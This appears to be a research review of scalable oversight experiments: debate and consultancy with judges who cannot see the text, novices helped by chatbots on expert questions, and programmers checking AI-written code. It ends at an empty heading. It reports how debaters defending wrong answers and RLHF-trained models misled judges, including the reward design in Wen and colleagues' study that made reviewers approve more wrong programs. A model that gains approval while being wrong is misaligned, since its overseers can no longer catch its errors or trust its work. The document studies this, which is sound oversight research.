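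The last column shows that the judges were less reliable than their accuracy suggests. A judge who gave probability *p* to the right answer, after extending the session *t* times, scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*. A judge who stopped immediately with 50% on each answer would score −1. One who put 95% on the wrong answer would score −4.3 before the penalty for length, so a few confident mistakes could cancel out many good verdicts. Only the human debates averaged above −1. In human consultancy, judges were right 74% of the time, and they would have scored −0.83 before the penalty if they had always stated 74% confidence. They actually scored −1.24. The penalty accounts for no more than about 0.2 of the difference, and the rest arose because judges were far too confident in their wrong verdicts.

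Judges rejected the wrong answer 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for it, and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were less accurate, at 74%, when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. GPT-4 lied badly, and a judge who caught it in a lie knew which answer to reject. When the consultant was honest, there was no lie to catch, so some doubt remained. GPT-4 also wasted its turns in debates, where 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

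The 2023 model's weak arguments may therefore explain why AI debate and AI consultancy did not differ significantly. Jones and colleagues found more recently that language models were more persuasive than people, so the human consultants are probably a better guide to current systems. The human consultants' success also matters for everyday use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

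### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested stronger AI debaters. In the main human experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive. The human judges came from a recruitment platform that had vetted them for fluent English and general reasoning. They earned $35 an hour and trained for a week on easier questions with the answers shown. The researchers then cut the group from 30 to 21, removing people who often disagreed with the other judges or explained their verdicts poorly. In the final test, the judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions without feedback.

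| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models without the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Earlier research found that people with unlimited access to the stories answered 89% of QuALITY's hard questions correctly. Khan and colleagues used a subset of clearer questions, on which readers would probably do better. Even so, the judges who saw only quotations and arguments came close to readers' accuracy, with 88% correct. This comparison uses access to the text as a proxy for expertise, and the readers answered without hearing a debate.

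With a model as judge, verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Selecting for persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the truth, but helped consultants more when they defended a falsehood. Human judges in a smaller experiment were also less accurate when weaker models debated. These results are encouraging for debate, but the researchers only selected among speeches and did not train a model to win, which might uncover dishonest strategies that sampling 16 speeches does not.

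Jones and colleagues found no truth advantage among uncommitted people. The judges in the hidden-text debates were also uncommitted, yet they usually chose the truth. Unlike the people Jones and colleagues studied, these judges heard from an opposing debater and had verified quotations.

The quotations seem to account for much of the judges' accuracy. In a survey of 16 of the judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. When Khan and colleagues tried different formats on a model judge, it was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent is there to present that evidence. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the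 right answer had quoted the wrong passages, which was the most common cause of error.

Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let judges steer a debate towards whatever confuses them. People who haven't read the story may not know what to ask.

### Why some judges did better than others

None of these judges had the text, but some were more accurate than others. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, and the best two were right in all 36 of their debates.

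Chance would produce some of this. If 15 judges heard ten debates each (150 in all, close to the actual 154), and each judge had an 84% chance of being right on any debate, about half of them would still score 90% or more. The perfect record over 36 debates is harder to explain by chance. Two judges with an 84% chance on each debate would get all 36 right between them about once in 500 attempts, although the result is less remarkable than that because they were picked out afterwards as the best pair.

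Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates how much judges vary in skill. The table below converts its estimates into percentages, where "weak" and "strong" mean one standard deviation below and above the middle judge. The figures are rough because each judge handled few sessions of each kind. The middle judge's accuracy can also differ from the group's average.

| Setting | Weak judge | Middle judge | Strong judge |
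|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The judge's skill mattered least in debates between people. When people argued, weak judges were nearly 20 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, while strong judges gained only 4 or 5 points. A good opponent apparently does some of the questioning that a weak judge would do badly. In consultancy with GPT-4, a weak judge did hardly better than chance, while a strong one was almost always right.

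Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern among their 21 judges. Accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy, and varied most when the consultant defended the wrong answer. Chance again explains part of this, because each judge faced only about 11 such consultancies, too few to measure anyone's skill precisely.

It is less clear why the better judges did better. Debating experience may explain it, but Michael and colleagues did not report accuracy by background, and most of their participants had such experience. The judges in the later experiment were not recruited as debaters and reached 88% accuracy, compared with 84% in the earlier one. Judges can evidently do well without debating experience, but it may still help, since the two experiments used different debaters and questions.

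Workers in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues improved slightly with practice, by about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten, with most of the gain coming after the first 20 questions. Workers who spent longer on each question were no more accurate. Workers who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, which suggests lasting individual differences. The strongest correlation, 0.43, was between accuracy with the passage alone and accuracy with the passage, excerpts and arguments. Because the passage-only condition involved no arguments, the shared skill may have been finding things quickly in a text.

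Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues seem to have made some of their mistakes by deciding too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, they stopped immediately after changing their minds. Judges had also missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong verdicts. But the researchers tagged only the mistakes, about two dozen, so it is unclear how often judges stopped early and were right. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, which gives little support to the idea that longer debates are better.

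Judges' own confidence was a more useful guide. In Khan and colleagues' non-interactive debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Confidence was less reliable in Michael and colleagues' human debates, where verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

### When nothing is hidden

Khan and colleagues had tried debate without a hidden text before settling on QuALITY. On nine of ten sets of questions, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. A weaker model, Claude 2, was no more accurate after reading debates between copies of GPT-4. The researchers concluded that hidden information was important for seeing any benefit from debate with the models of the time, so the 88% figure comes from a setting that suits debate.

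Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models for every role. They argued that hiding a text from the judge creates an artificial handicap, whereas a future AI would also surpass its overseers in reasoning and knowledge. Three of their nine tasks had a hidden article, and the other six had none and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of equal or lower ability judged.

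Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy in every type of task. When an article was hidden, debate also made all but the weakest judge more accurate than working alone, though every judge did better still by reading the article directly. On text-only questions with nothing hidden, debate helped one of the two middling judges slightly and made no significant difference to the other. The weakest judge was more accurate alone, and so was the judge that was the same model as the debaters. Listening to a debate can make a judge with some knowledge of its own less accurate. Hidden-text experiments cannot show this, because their judges know almost nothing about the text to begin with.

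Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to argue for. The judge was as convinced when the AI chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Adding an opponent helped the judge reject many more of the wrong answers, but also led it to reject some of the right ones. If human novices behave the same way, debate would help them catch more wrong answers partly by making them harder to persuade of any answer.

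*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also focuses on when a critic helps, again with only models as judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge that could see both the problem and the solution decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured success with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with open consultancy, adding a critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three pairings of models, though by only 7 for one of those three under simpler instructions. It had no significant effect for the other two pairings. Where the critic helped, judges became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, approving fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

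In the successful pairings, but not in the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones were also the most capable. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

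The second condition would be difficult for many human novices to meet. In the QuALITY experiments, software did an important part of the checking by confirming quotations, and an ordinary reader could do the rest. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can check the claim only by running the program or following the code. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater defending a false answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was true. A novice who could not verify either debater's account would have to judge by how convincing each one sounded.

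## Non-experts helped by a chatbot on expert questions

Judges in the hidden-text debates lacked only information. Sandwiching experiments can give novices a chatbot and test them on subjects such as law and surgery, where they also lack training.

### The original proposal

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) starts from the example of GPT-3, an early language model that was trained on a vast amount of medical text but tended to answer health questions as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to find ways for people less capable than a model to reach the same judgements as people more capable than the model. In one example, people who cannot program supervise a coding model. In another, people supervise a translation model while knowing only one of the two languages, with at most a dictionary for the other.

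The experts must stay out of the training process, which Cotra said in the comments she should have stressed more. If their knowledge got into the novices' tools, success would not show that the method works where there are no experts to consult. She hoped that a method that brought novices up to expert level in several fields would keep working after models surpassed the experts.

One commenter doubted that the problem would be easy to solve, because business owners and their lawyers have faced it for centuries. Even when the owner knows what a contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, the commenter expected that an owner with legal expertise would get a much better contract than one who had to rely on the lawyer.

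### The first test

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) simplified the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. The study also used an answer key instead of experts, so its results are evidence only about novices.

One task used MMLU, a set of four-option questions mostly from school, university and professional practice exams. The other used the QuALITY stories and allowed five minutes per question, which is too short to read the story. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to be helpful. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it or the web, and they learned the right answer after each question.

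The researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well without the chatbot. On MMLU this person scored 84%, against an average of 57% for the other four, and on QuALITY the figures were 89% and 49%. The two seemed unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
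| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, individuals using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone. This closed roughly two-fifths of the gap to the expert estimates, although the MMLU estimate is only a guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

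Leaving out the two high scorers makes sense in a sandwiching test, which needs people who know less than the model. But they were the study's closest thing to experts, so without them the results cannot show whether the assistant helps or misleads someone who already knows a lot.

The remaining participants made many of their mistakes confidently. On MMLU, the group vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Those questions accounted for about 16 of the group's 22 wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check.

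Participants credited their successes to careful questioning. They asked for specific facts before asking the question itself, and they tested each option as a separate true-or-false question after clearing the model's memory of the conversation. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

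### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and found a pattern that fits this account poorly. On MMLU, people wrote an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.60 in those that ended in a wrong one. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right, and people did best on questions where they never consulted the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

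Recchia and colleagues suggest that people on MMLU may have followed a simpler strategy of answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model told them. The transcripts don't prove this. People presumably talk for longer about questions they find hard, so short conversations would end in a correct answer more often even if cross-examination helped every time.

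A rough calculation shows that the strategy could have been enough. If people know some answers for certain and guess among four options on the other questions, a score of 57.2% means they know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, the combined score is about 76%, close to the actual 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, because people can't always tell which answers they know, and the model probably did poorly on many of the same questions. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, perhaps because people could check the model's quotations against the story.

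A person who answers the questions they know and takes the model's answer on the rest can do better than either would alone, without spotting a flaw in any argument. If the person knows a share *k* of the answers, and the model is right on a share *m* of those questions, the pair beats the model alone by *k*(1 − *m*), the share of all questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. The pair also beats the person alone, provided the model does better than guessing on the questions the person doesn't know.

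As models improve, *m* approaches 1 and the advantage disappears. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 out of 100 questions. A model that is right 57% of the time on every kind of question gets about 18 of those 43 wrong, and the person corrects them all. A better model answers 90 of the 100 correctly, including all 43 that the person knows. Its ten errors are all on questions the person cannot answer, so the person accepts them. The catch rate falls from 43% to zero, even though the person behaves the same way in both cases.

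Experts who rely on the same strategy stay useful for longer because they know more of the answers, but they too stop contributing once the model can answer everything they can. After that, any overseer must be able to find flaws in answers they could not have produced themselves, and MMLU accuracy doesn't measure that ability.

Accuracy can also understate a novice's ability to recognize when a chatbot is wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) points out that someone may correctly see that they should not rely on a model and still be unable to solve the problem. On a four-option question, a novice who rightly rejects the model's answer must still choose among the other three.

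### Questions few lay people can answer

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions whose answers lay people would rarely know. Each question had two options, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language based on formal logic. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. This was open consultancy because the AI gave its own answer.

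In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, typically for about seven minutes per question and without using the web. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

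Each participant saw exactly one question that the AI had got wrong when the researchers first asked it. In those 192 cases, the participant ended with the right answer 72 times, or 38%. Flipping a coin would have given the right answer half the time, but would also have rejected half of the AI's correct answers. The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the chatbot had switched to arguing for the right answer. Another 12 were due to misclicks, uninformed guesses and similar causes. In the other 40, about one in five of the AI's errors, the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from the chatbot's replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is wrong but consistent.

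Half of the participants first read a short AI argument for each option. They moved less towards the AI's own answer than the others did, and they were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the preregistered tests showed no significant benefit.

The main experiment gave people more time and better pay. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks at $17.50 per question. For each question, participants stated how likely each option was, saw an answer written by GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

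One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, and GPT-4 suggested looking up both words. A novice can make good progress on a question like that with a dictionary. The legal questions gave novices fewer chances to do this. One participant judged a piece of evidence admissible because it seemed to meet several exceptions to the hearsay rule, and saw no reason to favour the other answer, which was correct.

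People with the research guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, so neither group did better than GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. The guidance was not very good. Specialists who examined the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 points for the people who saw GPT-4's answer without guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone among the 106, while two others scored 50% and 58%. If each person who saw GPT-4's answer without guidance had had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller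 spread suggests that they mostly gave the same answers to the same questions, presumably GPT-4's. Seeing the AI's answer may have lowered the best researchers' scores and raised the worst researchers' scores, but ten people who were not randomly assigned are too few to establish that.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Participants in the main experiment began with little idea of the answers. Their average initial estimate was equivalent to giving the right option a probability of about 54%. They moved towards GPT-4's answer when they saw it, and further towards it after their research. This happened even when the answer was wrong, although the overall shift, measured in odds, was then about half as large as when GPT-4 was right.

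Some people who fail to find an error have good reason to become more confident. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a 20-minute search exposes one in five of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no error should raise their confidence from 75% to about 79%. Someone who finds an error should lower it to zero. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%, but in the experiment it rose.

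Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants seem to have treated support for any claim in GPT-4's answer as support for its conclusion. Several wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Confidence in wrong answers rose even among the 39 people who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. However, the web pages a lay person would find on these twelve questions may have supported the wrong answers, in which case bias would not explain all of the rise.

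The result weakens the case for novices as impartial judges. These novices had almost no position of their own, but they adopted the AI's within minutes and then researched the question as if it had been theirs from the start. The judges in the hidden-text debates were better protected because they heard two opposing answers without knowing which one the model would give. Recchia and colleagues suspect that overseers could be swayed even without seeing an AI's answer, if they can guess it and expect the AI to be right.

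### Whether medical or legal experience helped

Some of the 106 freelancers reported relevant experience. In the preregistered analysis, medical experience, legal experience and knowledge of a constructed language did not significantly predict the probability that people gave to the right answer (p was at least 0.26 for each). People with and without experience saw the same AI answers, so this comes close to the direct comparison of novices and experts that most studies lack. But reported experience is a poor proxy for expertise.

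According to the extended version, 16 people reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, and 3 had learned a constructed language. These figures include the ten people who worked without AI, so the numbers in the main analysis may be smaller. "Professional experience" included studying for the profession, so a first-year medical student and a surgeon counted the same. Having learned another constructed language, such as Esperanto, counted as experience with Lojban.

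The analysis also tested whether people with medical experience did better across all 48 questions, rather than just the surgery questions. The full set included questions on contracts and Lojban, where medical training doesn't help. If the questions were split equally among the four fields, a 12-point advantage on the surgery questions alone would have been only 3 points overall.

Accuracy scores in the two main groups typically varied by about 5 points, so by a rough estimate, a study with 16 experienced people and about 80 others had an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of about 4 points. To produce a difference that large, medical experience would have had to add about 15 points on the surgery questions, legal experience about 9 points on the two legal fields, or knowledge of a constructed language more than 30 points on Lojban.

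Real specialists might well exceed those thresholds. On GPQA, the science questions described earlier, experts working alone beat skilled outsiders by 31 points. The null result therefore makes it unlikely that the experienced people in this sample had that large an advantage in law or surgery after seeing GPT-4's answer and doing their research. They could still have had a smaller one, and practising lawyers and surgeons could have had a large one if they had been tested.

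The analysis also did not test whether experience made people better at telling GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. It pooled estimates made before and after people saw the AI's answer, and it did not separate experienced people's results by whether GPT-4 was right. Someone who resisted more of its errors but also more of its corrections could have ended up with an average score. A better test would compare lawyers with other people on the legal questions alone and calculate the helpful and harmful switch rates for each group. The data are public, but they include only ten people with legal experience, which is probably too few to settle the question.

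Recchia and colleagues say that the strong confirmation bias they observed may not carry over to settings where evaluation is easier, for example because the judges are experts. A lawyer would know which exceptions to the hearsay rule matter and could look for the one fact that rules them out. But a lawyer might not look for it after reading a confident answer, and experiments that give doctors wrong advice address that possibility more directly.

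General ability did not explain much either. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a numeracy test were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), but numeracy did not significantly predict results in the fuller statistical models.

### Later studies and the missing experts

No sandwiching study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked specialists to judge the same AI answers as the novices. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used the sandwiching design to test whether non-programmers can get an AI to specify the website they want. Their system replaces open-ended chat with a series of simple choices. Specifications written by Gemini 2.5 Pro met 55% of the user's requirements with this system, compared with 36% with ordinary chat. In most of the tests, however, one language model played the user and another replaced the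 expert evaluator. The study also measured how well users conveyed their wishes, which doesn't depend on their noticing that an AI is wrong.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of novices using AI with the results of experts who had only the internet. The novices scored higher on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. The AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The experts did not judge any AI answers, so the study cannot show whether they would have used the models better than the novices did.

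The conditions for sandwiching are becoming harder to meet. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues could assume that experts would outperform the model and could therefore grade its work. Where a model outperforms the experts too, they are no longer a reliable standard, and the answer-or-defer strategy is of little use. The person using the model may even make the results worse by overruling it when it is right or failing to draw out information it could provide.

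*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a way for lay people to improve on the accuracy of an AI fact-checker that outperforms them overall. In checking the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, lay raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. The AI then decided the cases in which it was confident, and people decided the other 280. On those 280 sentences, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI, and accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3%. This reverses the answer-or-defer strategy, because the AI answers first and defers to people when its confidence is low. The method works only while low confidence marks the cases the AI is likely to get wrong and people do better than the AI on those cases.

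Accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when raters could see the search results and quotations the AI had collected. Showing them the AI's verdict and its confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. That fits with what happened to the freelancers, who saw GPT-4's conclusion before they began their research and so had a verdict to confirm, unlike raters who see only evidence.

Jain and colleagues did not choose their raters for skill at checking facts, but the raters improved with practice, which is a weak proxy for expertise. As they improved, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that steered them towards an answer began to make them less accurate. Help that suits a novice may therefore be unsuitable for the same person after a few weeks of practice.

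## Programmers checking code written by AI

Unlike the freelancers researching surgery and Lojban, programmers who review AI-written code have training in the subject and can often run the program to see what it does. Code review is therefore a good test of how far expertise protects an overseer, especially when developers have trained the AI to win approval. Most of the experiments included only people who could program, so they provide evidence on only that group. The few studies that split people by experience mostly measured something other than how well they caught errors.

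### A model trained to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a small model's answers before and after RLHF. The programming reviewers were ten university students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python and some of whom had tried competitive programming. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write tests and run the code. Another 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with a passage from the QuALITY dataset to judge the model's answer to a question about it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

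| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |
| Reading, reward based on judgements of this task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |

Training the model hardly changed how often its programs were right, but reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more of them. The share of incorrect programs they caught fell from about 70% to 52%, and their verdicts were little better than chance. The reviewers put in no less effort, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 before, and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more errors after the training, although with so few people the result was only just statistically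 significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues designed the reward in the programming task to imitate these reviewers. In a pilot, reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. This reward's correlation with the reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between reviewers (0.63). When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

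Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare more and less capable evaluators. The programmers made fewer errors than the readers, but the two groups had different tasks and time limits, so the difference cannot be attributed to expertise.

The reading results have since come into doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut each story to about a tenth of the average story's length, so in most cases the model could not have worked out the answer. They repeated one of the two reading set-ups with full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering, and accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human judging. The original team replied that such truncation is common in practice and that a reward model without the story resembles a person with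 no time to check it.

The fault was smaller in the programming task, where the software cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the shortened descriptions explained most of the effect. Their criticism mainly concerns how readily ordinary training produces a misleading model. Whatever the cause, competent programmers approved many more wrong programs from this model after its training than before.

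### Reviewers with an AI critic

Ten minutes is a short time to check a difficult program. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers who took about 50 minutes per task. They came from the pool of contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and had a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals. Contractors had inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT so that the locations of the errors were known.

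Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, caught many more of these bugs than the reviewers. The reviewers raised far fewer false alarms, meaning reports of nonexistent bugs or complaints about trivia. Reviewers wrote more complete reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. With its help, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, and raised fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so their expertise seems to have helped mainly in filtering its claims.

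McAleese and colleagues gave three main reasons for the reviewers' low catch rate. The most important was that unassisted reviewers made fewer comments. The second was that reviewers lacked some relevant knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, so five years of Python experience did not make them experts on every Python program. The third was that some bugs were difficult. The inserted bugs were also harder to find than the natural errors in the study, so the results may understate how well these reviewers did in their usual work.

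CriticGPT also reviewed answers, mostly not involving code, that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers. The comparison is somewhat biased in CriticGPT's favor, because people rechecked only the answers in which it had reported a problem.

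Another experiment from the same year found less benefit. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gave some of its 29 developers reviews written by ChatGPT, and the only significant gain was that they found more minor issues. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which summarises the experiment, the AI reviews redirected developers' attention without helping them find more serious issues or saving them time. All these 2024 experiments used models that are now old. OpenAI has since started using AI to review all its internal code changes, and Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, lists over-reliance by developers as one of the resulting risks.

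### Whether more experienced programmers judge better

The most informative recent test of experience asked programmers to check assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that a program's result must meet, for example that a list is in order. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by older OpenAI models. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. AI-written explanations did not improve their accuracy, and incomplete ones made them more confident than no explanation did.

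A reviewer with this record would be of little use with a good AI. If 90 of 100 assertions were correct, the reviewer would reject about 23 of the correct ones and 5 of the 10 incorrect ones, so more than four in five rejections would be mistaken.

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. The study directly compared more and less experienced people judging the same kind of AI output, but everyone could program, so none were complete novices. It could also have missed a moderate difference, because two-thirds of the participants were professional developers and each participant contributed only about eight usable answers. By a rough estimate, it had an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap between the professionals and the rest. Experienced people could also have caught more of the incorrect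 assertions while rejecting more of the correct ones, which a test of overall accuracy would not show.

Other studies suggest that less experienced programmers are more receptive to AI. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), people with one year of programming experience rated AI explanations of bugs higher on all five scales than people with three years did. The more experienced group also distinguished more sharply between explanations. In the field, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that the least experienced developers acted on AI review comments five times as often as the most experienced. Neither result shows who judged better, because a novice who accepts more comments may be accepting more good ones, more bad ones or both.

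*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) comes closer to measuring the consequences. Novice programmers with AI help solved clearly more debugging tasks than novices without it, while experienced programmers did slightly better without it. Programmers who knew the language very well may have been an exception, since they seemed to gain the most from AI help. The researchers conjecture that long practice in the language had taught these programmers to spot bad suggestions. If so, general programming experience is a poor substitute for knowledge of the specific domain, as it was for the contractors who did not know the libraries.

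People who cannot program depend on the AI's description of what its code does. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in AI analyses of sales data, warned them repeatedly that the AI made mistakes, and offered bonuses to the three best performers. The participants still missed serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge to notice. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, which any marketer knows to consider. They were novices in data analysis, and often failed to apply their marketing knowledge when the question appeared in technical form. Setting out the AI's steps separately helped with one simple flaw, which eight of nine people then caught, compared with five of ten before.

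### More code than reviewers can read

Even a skilled reviewer needs time to find an error. In the assertion experiment, programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one. When the assertion was correct, programmers took about the same time whether or not they judged it correctly. Kaufman and colleagues did not vary the time available, so the programmers who spent longer on incorrect assertions may have caught more of them because they were better programmers.

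At work, AI increases the amount of code to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the volume of AI-assisted changes is outpacing reviewers' capacity. In its survey, developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. Inexperienced developers add to the reviewers' work. In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied 22,953 proposed changes from people using AI coding agents and warn that replacing experienced developers with novices may require more reviewers.

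*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues labelled some human-written code as AI-generated and tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners. The label made them look at the code for longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of more detailed inspection. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time uncovered more bugs.

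One company's records give no clear sign that faulty AI code was getting past reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The study calls this result suggestive because it could not link each fix to the change that caused the bug.

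### Optimising against a class of judges

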